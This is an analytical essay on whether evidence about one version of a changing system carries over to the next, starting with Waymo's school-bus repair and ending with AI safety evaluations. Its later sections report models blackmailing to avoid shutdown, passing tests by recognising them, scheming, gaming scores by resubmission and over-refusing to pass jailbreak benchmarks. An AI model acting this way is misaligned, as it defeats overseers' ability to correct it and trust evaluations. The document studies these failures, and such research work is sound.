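On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car slowing to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continuing while the stop arm was still out, which the company later identified as the first known case. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers had seen that their cars were passing buses more often, and that month they found the cause and wrote a repair. A safety committee decided on 30 October not to wait for the next scheduled release. Waymo installed the repair across the fleet between 5 and 17 November "following successful validation", according to the form, which doesn't describe the validation.

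Violations continued during those twelve days. Austin ISD, the city's school district, wrote to Waymo on 20 November that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week (*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). Five came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

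The district concluded that the updates were not working. But Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025) reports that the bus cameras had filmed all 19 incidents by 14 November. The rollout ended three days later, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the faulty version. Those incidents discredit Waymo's assurance to the district, but they don't show that the repair failed.

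Later incidents are better evidence of whether the repair worked. In December, Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which in practice recorded a repair it had already made. The company said it believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*), and declined to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school. Early that month, the school district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and the company ran two of its cars there for four hours. "After that, they had another two or three violations," the district's transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations in total.

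One of these later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Several human drivers went past. The car sent a remote assistant, an employee who advises the software when it is unsure, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

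That car had stopped and waited, as the November repair was meant to ensure. The software may well have met a requirement such as "do not move off to clear the way for a school bus", but the service as a whole still sent a car past children boarding a bus. A repair can pass verification while the product fails validation, because the product includes the person in Michigan as well as the software.

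On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. NHTSA will use the query to assess whether the repair was adequate and to examine what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A query is a set of questions to the manufacturer, not a finding that the repair failed, though it can lead to a further recall.

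Waymo reported no collisions from the fault when it filed the recall. It now says that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has had no citations since March. Bot Mutiny quotes this statement in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) but could not check it. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that the company has also welcomed further talks on how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

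### How well did the repair work?

NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the repair shows that the cars kept passing buses, but not whether they did so less often. The faulty release was on most cars for about nine weeks before the rollout ended. Almost a year then passed before the query, or about 40 weeks excluding a ten-week summer holiday. Even if the repair had cut weekly incidents by three-quarters, most would still have come after it. A growing fleet would further increase that share. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

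Austin's counts give a rough idea of when violations became less frequent. The district recorded five more between its November letter and mid-January, which was perhaps five weeks of term. The old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced seven or eight, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time, so these figures are consistent with either a modest improvement or none. By early March the district had issued 25 tickets, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). If tickets and violations are the same count, that is only one more in about seven weeks, when the old rate would have produced around ten. That decline is too large to be luck, but it appears two months after the repair.

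Waymo's clean record since March covers about 20 weeks of term. By the rule of three, it is compatible with at most 0.15 citations a week, or one every seven weeks, which would be a tenfold improvement on the previous autumn. However, violations could go uncited, because a citation depends on somebody recording the car. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a violation, as Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The record also describes the software that Waymo has run since March, whereas NHTSA is asking about the repair of November 2025, so the present cars could be fine even if that repair was inadequate.

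The recall may also have addressed only one of several faults. Waymo attributes 12 citations to that fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin had counted 19 violations by then. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), and May is three months before the release that Waymo blames. Some of the unexplained incidents may have had another cause, which the November repair would not have fixed.

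There is also no agreement about how Waymo compares with human drivers at stopping for school buses. Cameras in Austin record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by people. Koopman notes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that when a television station asked about the buses, Waymo replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. That is a good record, but it doesn't measure how often the cars illegally pass school buses. Koopman's back-of-the-envelope estimate is that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at stopping for them. Settling this would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars had met and how many a typical driver meets.

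The session in the car park could not have settled it. Suppose each of the two cars met a bus every two minutes for four hours. Even if the cars had handled all 240 encounters correctly, their true failure rate could still have been one bus in 80. The encounters were also alike, since they all took place in one car park on one day, without traffic or hurrying children. According to the Texas Tribune, the purpose was to collect data to help the cars recognise and respond to the buses' signals, which is development work. The session was sensible, but its results could not also prove that the work had succeeded.

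### Regressions that a better average conceals

A regression is a fault that a new version has and the previous version did not. In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and retest only those. This approach can miss a fault like the school-bus one, where Waymo's engineers had changed the predictions and a feature nobody had altered then moved cars past buses. Testing each part separately might have found nothing, because the harm came from the combination.

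Retraining a neural network makes tracing harder still, since training usually adjusts all the parameters at once. Two versions can then differ anywhere. In 2021, Sijie Yan and colleagues gave a name to the damage in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper on updating image classifiers. A negative flip is a test example that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The reverse is a positive flip, and

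change in accuracy = share of positive flips − share of negative flips

Suppose a model makes 1,000 mistakes on 10,000 road scenes and its successor makes 800, raising accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent. The successor may have corrected 200 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 500 and made 300 new ones. The two accuracies alone don't show which happened. The 300 new mistakes would matter little if they all involved calling parked vans lorries, but they could include misidentifying every school bus in the set.

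A new random seed can be enough to change a model's behaviour, as D'Amour and colleagues found, even if the developer changes nothing on purpose. In the example above, two models trained in the same way might each make 1,000 mistakes and share only half of them. Replacing one with the other would leave accuracy at exactly 90 per cent but swap 500 old mistakes for 500 new ones. Users may have learned to work around the old ones.

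Yan and colleagues train the new model partly to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples the old one got right. They also found that combining several networks reduces negative flips, because each network's peculiar mistakes count for less. Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple applied the same idea to language models in 2024. They trained a small add-on to keep an updated model consistent with its predecessor, and cut negative flips by up to 40 per cent in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

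Any developer can count flips with little extra work, because the count uses only the two sets of answers already needed to measure accuracy. EvalRx's developers, for example, reported both kinds of flip for their chart-reading repair. But the count covers only the examples in the test. If a test contains no school bus waiting with its stop arm out, a new version can begin to fail in that situation without producing a negative flip. A new model that preserves everything the old one got right may also still be unsafe if the old model was unsafe.

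### Why fixing every known fault may remove little risk

Even if an update causes no regressions and each repair works perfectly, a developer who has fixed every known fault may not have good grounds for calling the system safe. The strength of those grounds depends on how many faults the risk is spread across. Koopman made this argument in 2018 and returns to it in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*.

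If a fleet has one dangerous incident per 10,000 hours, and ten equally common hazards cause them all, each hazard causes an incident once in 100,000 hours. Over a million hours the fleet has about 100 incidents, roughly ten from each hazard, and the chance that at least one hazard never appears is less than one in 2,000. Engineers who fix every hazard they have seen remove practically all of the risk.

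Now suppose the same total comes from 100,000 hazards, each of which causes an incident once in a billion hours. A million hours again produce about 100 incidents, but almost every one has a different cause. The engineers find and fix 100 hazards, which removes 0.1 per cent of the risk. In the next million hours, the fleet will have about 100 more incidents, nearly all of a kind nobody has seen before.

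| How the hazards share the risk | Incidents in the first million hours | Incidents in the next million, after every fix |
|---|---|---|
| Ten common hazards | 100 | Practically none |
| Half from ten common hazards, half from 100,000 rare ones | 100 | 50 |
| 100,000 rare hazards | 100 | 99.9 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, and it is the most misleading for a developer. The incident rate halves after the first round of repairs, which looks like the start of a trend. The second round barely lowers the rate, because the common hazards are already gone.

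Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very many rare events together account for a large share of the total. Koopman compares the problem to working out a lottery's payouts from a million purchased tickets, which will probably not include the grand prize. A heavy tail is also likely on the road, because ordinary things combine in so many ways. A driverless car must wait at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must stay until the worker turns the sign. If the sign is folded against the side of a school bus, the car should ignore it. A training set may contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs and still lack a combination that the car needs to handle.

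Driving more miles helps, but slowly. A fleet would have to drive about 690 million hours, or 17 billion miles at 25 miles per hour, to encounter half of the 100,000 rare hazards. It would also have 50,000 incidents, because in this example each hazard is discovered only when it causes one. Near misses and simulation can reveal some hazards before they cause an incident, but only if someone recognises the near miss or thinks to simulate the scene.

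A developer can estimate which row of the table applies to their own fleet from the incidents it has already had. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. One counts the incidents whose cause has appeared exactly once, and then

rate of incidents from causes not yet seen ≈ causes seen exactly once ÷ hours driven

With ten common hazards, every cause has appeared several times, so the estimate is zero. With 100,000 rare ones, about 100 causes have appeared once, and the estimate is 100 incidents per million hours, which is correct. The mixed case gives about 50. This estimate is much more useful to a regulator than the number of faults fixed, because it measures the absolute risk that remains after the repairs. It still assumes that the repairs work and that the system does not otherwise change. It also depends on how incidents are grouped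 by cause. A company that filed every school-bus incident under "school buses" would have counted the remote assistant's error and the software fault as one cause.

The strict arithmetic assumes that engineers must fix hazards one at a time, but retraining a network may fix several at once. A network that learns to recognise a child in a yellow raincoat may also get better with red raincoats and umbrellas. If each repair dealt with a thousand related hazards, 100 repairs could in principle deal with all 100,000. Engineers cannot assume this will happen, though, and Koopman points out that retraining may not fix even the fault it was aimed at. He speculates that end-to-end learning, in which one network does the whole task from camera to steering, makes unwanted behaviour hard to remove. Waymo explains the school-bus fault without that theory, as the result of two parts of the software working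 badly together.

Koopman doesn't ask developers to catch every rare hazard. Companies already use remote assistants to supply common sense when the software encounters something new, and he regards them as essential for now. This works only if the software can detect that it needs help and the assistant understands the scene, has enough time and control to act, and gives the right answer. On 12 January the software requested help in time, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. The assistants' error rate is therefore part of the risk, and a developer who relies on them has to measure it.

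### Forecasting from a falling failure rate

Engineers use reliability growth models as a more formal way to turn a history of repairs into evidence. These models fit a curve to the failures observed during development to estimate the present failure rate, and sometimes the future one. This gives an absolute figure, which a claim of improvement alone does not.

One of the earliest, which Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda published in 1972, assumes that a program starts with *N* faults, that each causes failures at the same rate φ, and that engineers remove each fault perfectly when it first causes a failure. After *i* repairs,

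failure rate = φ × (*N* − *i*)

With ten faults that each cause a failure once in 100,000 hours, the average wait for the first failure is 10,000 hours. The wait rises to about 11,100 hours for the second, 12,500 for the third, and 100,000 for the tenth. An engineer can use the lengthening gaps to estimate *N* and φ, and so how many faults remain.

Bev Littlewood objected that faults are not equally common. Testing tends to reveal the frequent ones first, so early repairs help more than later ones. If a model gives every repair the same benefit, its predictions will be too optimistic. Edward Adams of IBM found in 1984 that about a third of the faults in the company's large software products would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing such a fault barely improves reliability, and any repair may introduce a worse one.

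Another family of models makes no attempt to count faults. It assumes that total failures grow as a power of the time *t*:

failures so far = *a* × *t*ᵇ

current failure rate = *b* × (failures so far) ÷ *t*

If *b* is 1, the system isn't improving, and if it is less than 1, failures are becoming rarer. Say a fleet has had 40 failures in its first million hours, and the best-fitting curve has *b* = 0.5. Its average rate is 40 per million hours, but its current rate is only 20. On the same curve, the rate would fall to one per million hours after a total of 400 million hours and 800 failures. With this formula, the developer can claim credit for past improvement and calculate how much longer the improvement has to continue.

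Engineers can test such a model by using it to predict the next few failures and then checking the predictions against when those failures occur. If it has predicted well for a long time, they can reasonably rely on its estimate of the current failure rate, at least where failures are frequent enough to check. Extrapolating to a rate of one failure in a billion hours is subject to the limit that Butler and Finelli described.

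The forecast also depends on the future resembling the past. The cars must keep driving in similar places, someone must record the failures, and updates must not introduce new kinds of fault faster than before. Waymo's August release broke the last condition. A curve fitted to the summer's data on school buses would not have predicted what happened in September, because the cause did not yet exist. Koopman argues that expansion threatens the first condition, since more cars in more cities will meet more unfamiliar situations.

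### When past safe operation supports a changed system

Past safe operation is still some evidence of safety, even for a system that keeps changing. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini quantify this evidence in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), which examines the common practice of running a new system on a small scale and expanding the service if nothing goes wrong. They show that this practice is sound under the right conditions, and that it supports moderate confidence in safety over the near future before there is enough data to prove a very low failure rate.

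A simplified version of the argument starts with some confidence *q*, earned before operation begins, that the system has no dangerous fault at all in its intended use. If it does have one, with an unknown failure rate λ, then

chance of *s* more safe hours after *t* safe hours = [*q* + (1 − *q*) × e^(−λ(*t* + *s*))] ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*) × e^(−λ*t*)]

Nobody knows λ, so a cautious engineer assumes the value that gives the lowest chance of safe operation. After some safe running, that is an intermediate value, because a system with a very high λ would probably have failed already and one with a very low λ would probably survive. Suppose *q* is 90 per cent. Before the system has run, the engineer can promise only a 90 per cent chance that it will get through any long period safely. After *t* safe hours, the chance of another *t* safe hours is at least 97.4 per cent, and the chance of another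 tenth of *t* is at least 99.6 per cent.

Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion would put the chance of another *t* safe hours at only one half. The difference comes entirely from *q*, so the method works only for a developer who already has independent grounds for confidence. For that developer, it supports small steps more strongly than large ones. After a fleet has driven a million safe hours, the developer has good reason to run it for another 100,000, but much less reason to run it for another ten million.

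An update changes the calculation because the *t* safe hours belong to the old version. They support the new one only to the extent that engineers have reason to think it is no worse. If they are 95 per cent sure of that, for reasons independent of the fleet's record, the guaranteed chance of another *t* safe hours falls from 97.4 to about 92.5 per cent. More driving by the old version could bring this closer to 95 per cent but never above it, because it would not reduce the doubt about the update itself.

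A developer could support the 95 per cent figure with its history of updates. By the rule of three, it would need about 60 in a row without a dangerous regression, all made and checked in much the same way. It could also examine what the change affects, rerun tests for every known hazard, or install the update on a few cars first. A trial on a few cars has to last long enough to show whether the repair worked. At Austin's old rate of 1.5 violations a week, even the whole fleet would have had a 22 per cent chance of a week with none if the repair had done nothing. The chance of two such weeks in a row would have been 5 per cent.

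Even complete certainty that the new version is better does not allow a developer to treat the old version's record as its own. Littlewood, Kizito Salako, Strigini and Xingyu Zhao proved this surprising result in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (2020). A small example shows how it can happen:

1. The evidence about an old system leaves two possibilities, equally likely. It fails either once in 100 trips or once in a million.
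2. An update is certain not to make it worse. If the old system failed once in 100 trips, the new one fails once in 10,000. If it failed once in a million, nothing changes.
3. The new system completes 1,000 trips without failing.

An engineer who carries over the old odds will reason that a system that fails once in 100 trips would almost never complete 1,000 without a failure, and will conclude that the new system almost certainly fails only once in a million. But a system that fails once in 10,000 trips completes 1,000 without a failure about 90 per cent of the time. There is still a 48 per cent chance that the new system fails this often, which is 100 times more often than the engineer believes. The update did improve the system, but it also made a fault that the test would have caught rare enough that the test usually misses it.

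### What a developer can carry over

Much of what a developer learned from an old version is about the world and remains true after an update. For example, school buses still extend their stop arms, children still cross in front of them, and drivers behind still grow impatient. Lists of hazards, descriptions of past incidents and measured rates of human crashes remain useful. Test scenarios do too, until repeated use in choosing between versions makes them unreliable.

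Recordings are more limited. A company can feed last year's camera images to this year's software and check whether it still recognises a bus. But once the new software would brake or turn where the old software did not, the recording no longer shows what the car would see or how other drivers would respond. A simulator can fill in their responses, but the evidence then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

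Test results and safe miles are evidence about one version of a system, and applying them to another version requires an argument. Robotics research shows how easily such an argument can fail. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, an October survey of robots that learn from their own practice, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) ask what makes a gain last. Their running example is a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. Engineers may find a fix that works, then lose it when they replace the gripper. Even if the new gripper is better in every respect, the evidence for the fix came from the old one. The survey also cites work in which robots collected more practice data on their own, but the gains were modest, levelled off and sometimes reversed. Luo and colleagues conclude that the amount of data and the accuracy of individual components are unreliable guides to progress.

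An automatic check can mistake a robot's light touch for a firm grasp, and training will then reinforce the error. In that case, the robot's recorded success rate rises with each version, but its real success rate may not. None of those results can safely be carried over to a new version, however consistent they look.

If a developer withdraws a faulty update and restores the previous version unaltered, the evidence for that version applies again, as long as the conditions of use are the same. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o within days. Going back is harder with physical machines, because restoring the software does not repair what the faulty version broke, and the developer also loses any improvements in the update. Waymo released new software instead. Its November release combined the repair with "other enhancements" to how the cars behave around school buses, so the years of driving before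 August 2025 were not a record of that version either.

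## What happens when a safety test is used to train the model?

After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test future models for sycophancy before launch. If a model fails such a test, its developer can discard it and train another by a different method, or keep training the same model until it passes. Either way, the developer ends up with a model that passes, but passing is much weaker evidence that the model isn't sycophantic if it was trained to pass the test.

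### What a pass on an unused test is worth

Researchers call a model aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Suppose a developer has a long list of training recipes, of which one in ten produces an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned models pass.

If the developer trains 1,000 models without using the test, 100 will be aligned, and 90 of those will pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 will also pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

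chance that a passing model is aligned = (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The developer can pick a recipe at random, train a model, test it, and start again with another recipe if it fails. Since 18 per cent of models pass, this takes between five and six attempts on average. The model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, up from 10 per cent before the test.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to each model's training loss. The result depends on the easiest way to pass. Perhaps every misaligned model that fails could pass after a small change to its parameters, while remaining misaligned. For example, a model that lies might learn to recognise the test's questions and answer only those honestly. Training works by small changes, so it will probably make this one. All 1,000 models then pass, but only 100 are aligned, so the chance that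 a passing model is aligned is still 10 per cent.

Nobody can say in general whether training on the test will make a failing model aligned or only teach it to pass. In this example, 810 misaligned models fail at first, and training would have to make 400 of them aligned to do as well as rejecting the failures. The case against training on the test therefore assumes that a model can learn to pass more easily than it can become aligned.

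Even a test that was not used in training helps little if it is weak and aligned models are rare. If only 1 per cent of training recipes produce an aligned model, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. Passing seven such tests would raise the chance to slightly more than half, provided the tests' errors were independent. Independence is hard to achieve, because a model that can recognise one safety test will probably recognise others.

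### Why rejecting models also wears out a test

If the developer draws every recipe at random and ignores the reasons for each failure, the test stays just as informative however many models fail it. Real developers study the failures and adjust the next recipe, which leaks information about the test into development, as with any reused test set. Some adjustments will make models better aligned, but others will only help misaligned models pass. If the pass rate of misaligned models rises from 10 to 50 per cent while everything else stays the same, a passing model has only a 17 per cent chance of being aligned.

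A long run of failures is also a bad sign in itself, because recipes from the same group of researchers tend to share assumptions and so may all fail. Suppose the figure of one in ten is an average of two equally likely possibilities, that one recipe in five works or that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If ten models have failed and the eleventh passes, its chance is only 19 per cent, because the failures have made it much more likely that no recipe works.

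### The case for training on a good measure

Some alignment researchers reply that certain measures are worth more in training than in reserve. Bayes' rule can also express this argument, using odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false):

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on the test pushes the ratio in brackets towards 1, where a pass provides no evidence. But it may also raise the odds, before the test, that the model is aligned. If it increased the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent, the developer would do better than by reserving the test, even if every model then passed. If the share rose only to 30 per cent, reserving the test would have been better.

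Training on a safety test could help if it is done early, when the model may be too weak to fake a pass. This might shape what the model pursues, and the effect could persist as the model grows more capable. The test could also help a developer that can afford only one large training run, which has an 82 per cent chance of producing a model that fails the reserved test. The developer may then feel pressure to release that model anyway. It could reduce that risk by using the test on small trial runs to find out which recipes are worth scaling up.

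These are good reasons not to ban safety tests from training altogether, but a developer that trains on a test needs other evidence that its models are aligned. If every model passes, the developer cannot tell from the test whether 60 per cent of them are aligned or 10 per cent. It can learn that only from a test that training did not affect. Several research teams have now compared results on the two kinds of test.

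### Anthropic's blackmail scenarios

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from many developers sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. A longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), describes how the company tried to train the behaviour away.

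Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to pursue its goal by unethical means. These gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers then generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on transcripts in which it resisted. For comparison, they trained it on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice.

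| Extra training | Amount of training data (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining the ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but the researchers also ran an automated assessment that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the honeypot lookalikes nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the honeypots but did not improve the model's results on this wider assessment. The model trained to give advice did best on it. Kutasov and colleagues call training on lookalikes risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

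The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations very different from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained by the broader methods. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test. Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weaker evidence of good behavior in other situations than Opus 4.5's, because Haiku 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the test.

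Even Opus 4.5's score doesn't come from a fully unused test. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their training data by how well the resulting models did on the honeypots, which made the honeypots a validation set in the machine-learning sense. The wider assessment is better evidence that the advice worked, though they used an older version of that assessment.

The researchers think the advice worked because it taught the model reasons as well as correct behaviour. Claude produced the training data by rewriting each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. When the researchers left out this step, the honeypot rate was 19 per cent. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though the material was unrelated to the blackmail scenario.

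What a model learns from an example also depends on its earlier training. In a toy experiment, Anthropic gave two models different descriptions of the values they should have, then trained both on identical examples about cheese preferences. The models then expressed different values about subjects like art and transport. A developer who saw only the cheese examples would have had no reason to expect this difference.

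These experiments support the reply that alignment training can improve behaviour well beyond the examples used in training. They also show why the developer needs the wider test to find out whether behaviour has improved that broadly. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They do not fully understand why some methods worked better than others, and they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover.

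### How far repairs carry to unseen tests

In a more systematic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy, and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and trying to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

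The researchers measured each gain by

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a score from 40 to 70 out of 100 closes half the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares they closed on each benchmark. This mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so the agents could not do well by sacrificing one benchmark for another. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions.

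For each fault, the researchers held out another benchmark that they never mentioned to the agents. Some of these held-out benchmarks differed more than others from the ones the agents worked on. For deception, the researchers used a separate benchmark with new incentives to deceive. For prompt injection, the model had to use software tools, which the agents' benchmarks did not involve. For power seeking, the held-out benchmark used only new games from the same collection, which is a less demanding check. The agents' highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults.

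Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods. They acknowledge that this turned the held-out benchmark into a validation set, and that only one further check of the target models remained a true test. That check used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents a scenario and talks with the model. An AI judge then scores the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The repaired models did better than the originals for almost every fault and length of conversation. The improvement persisted when the team applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

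This is good evidence that the repairs did more than help models pass particular benchmarks. Its independence is limited, though, because Claude models proposed the methods, conducted the audits and judged the results, and may share blind spots. Serious faults could also remain despite the scores. The winning repair for deception still scored 5.7 out of 10 in a closer audit.

In that audit, the researchers compared methods from different places on the agents' leaderboard for two of the faults. For prompt injection, the audit score fell from 7.8 for a method near the bottom to 2.5 for one in the middle and 2.1 for the winner. For deception, it fell from 8.1 near the bottom to 5.4 in the middle, but the winner's 5.7 was no better. The agents had continued to raise the benchmark scores for deception without making the model measurably safer in the audit. Because they audited only four methods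 for each fault, the researchers could not tell whether progress had stopped or had become too slow to detect.

The results were much worse when the agents had only one benchmark to improve. In one run on prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents had not worked on, it closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on the other, making the model more vulnerable. The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Three teams of agents each improved their scores on a different benchmark, but on average their winning methods made almost no difference to the benchmarks they had not worked on.

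The jailbreak experiment also showed that a model can pass a safety test by refusing nearly everything, harmful or not. On one benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1 per cent of the gap, compared with 28.6 per cent for the methods that did not. The researchers caught this because they separately checked whether the model refused harmless requests.

Their checks for other side effects were less sensitive. The chosen repairs lowered the models' instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. The test was too small to distinguish drops of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance, so all ten methods passed. A developer who reported only that the repaired models had "passed the capability check" would hide a probable regression.

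Anthropic highlights a comparison that exaggerates the agents' advantage, in which they closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception and human researchers closed 20 per cent. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. A monitor also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of these, the agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

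Finally, Chen and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best raised the model's alignment score on Petri to 65 per cent, close to the released model's 72 per cent. Petri had been used to test the small models, but this time the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so the 65 per cent is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

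### Did anti-scheming training remove the behaviour or hide it?

A test that was properly held out of training can still give a misleading result if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, encountered this problem when they tried to stop models from scheming (pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else).

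OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, because the researchers could not observe scheming directly. They taught two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written principles before acting. The principles forbade covert actions and strategic deception, and required the models to report violations and to raise uncertainties with a person.

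To test whether the effect of training carried over to other environments, the researchers used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which others had built independently using different methods from those behind the training environments. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction. In a separate evaluation, based on conversations representative of real use, deception fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two results differently, so they are not directly comparable, and says it does not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

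The training had also made the models more likely to realise that they were being tested. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about a test, and rarer when they added it. Since they had changed only the reasoning, awareness of the test must have influenced what the models did.

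The experiment does not establish how much of the thirtyfold fall came from awareness of being tested, which could in principle account for all of it. Suppose a model takes covert actions in 20 per cent of situations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. If it recognises 35 per cent of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 13 per cent. If training teaches it to recognise 98 per cent of them, they will measure 0.4 per cent, although its behaviour in real use has not changed.

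That extreme case is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because deception also fell by more than half in the realistic conversations. OpenAI concludes that the training appears to reduce scheming, but that models may scheme more in situations that don't look like tests. It also found that models became more aware of being tested during ordinary training to make them more capable. A developer who reuses an old safety test on each new model may therefore see the score improve only because newer models are better at recognising tests. If models stop mentioning tests in their written reasoning, editing that reasoning will no longer reveal the problem.

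### Models that side with their grader

A model might pass a safety test without suspecting that it is being tested, because training has taught it to do whatever scores well. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, an automated grader usually scores them, and training strengthens those that score highly. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two strategies produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to tell them apart.

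They made two copies of a model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy read thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other read documents in which the preferences were reversed. Both styles work equally well, so the researchers could then set ordinary programming tasks and count the quotation marks:

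preference for the grader = rate of single quotes when the grader likes them − rate when the leadership likes them

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a trap. They first tried the method on models each trained to please one of three targets: the grader, the leadership or users. It usually identified the correct target, though the model trained to please users still leaned towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

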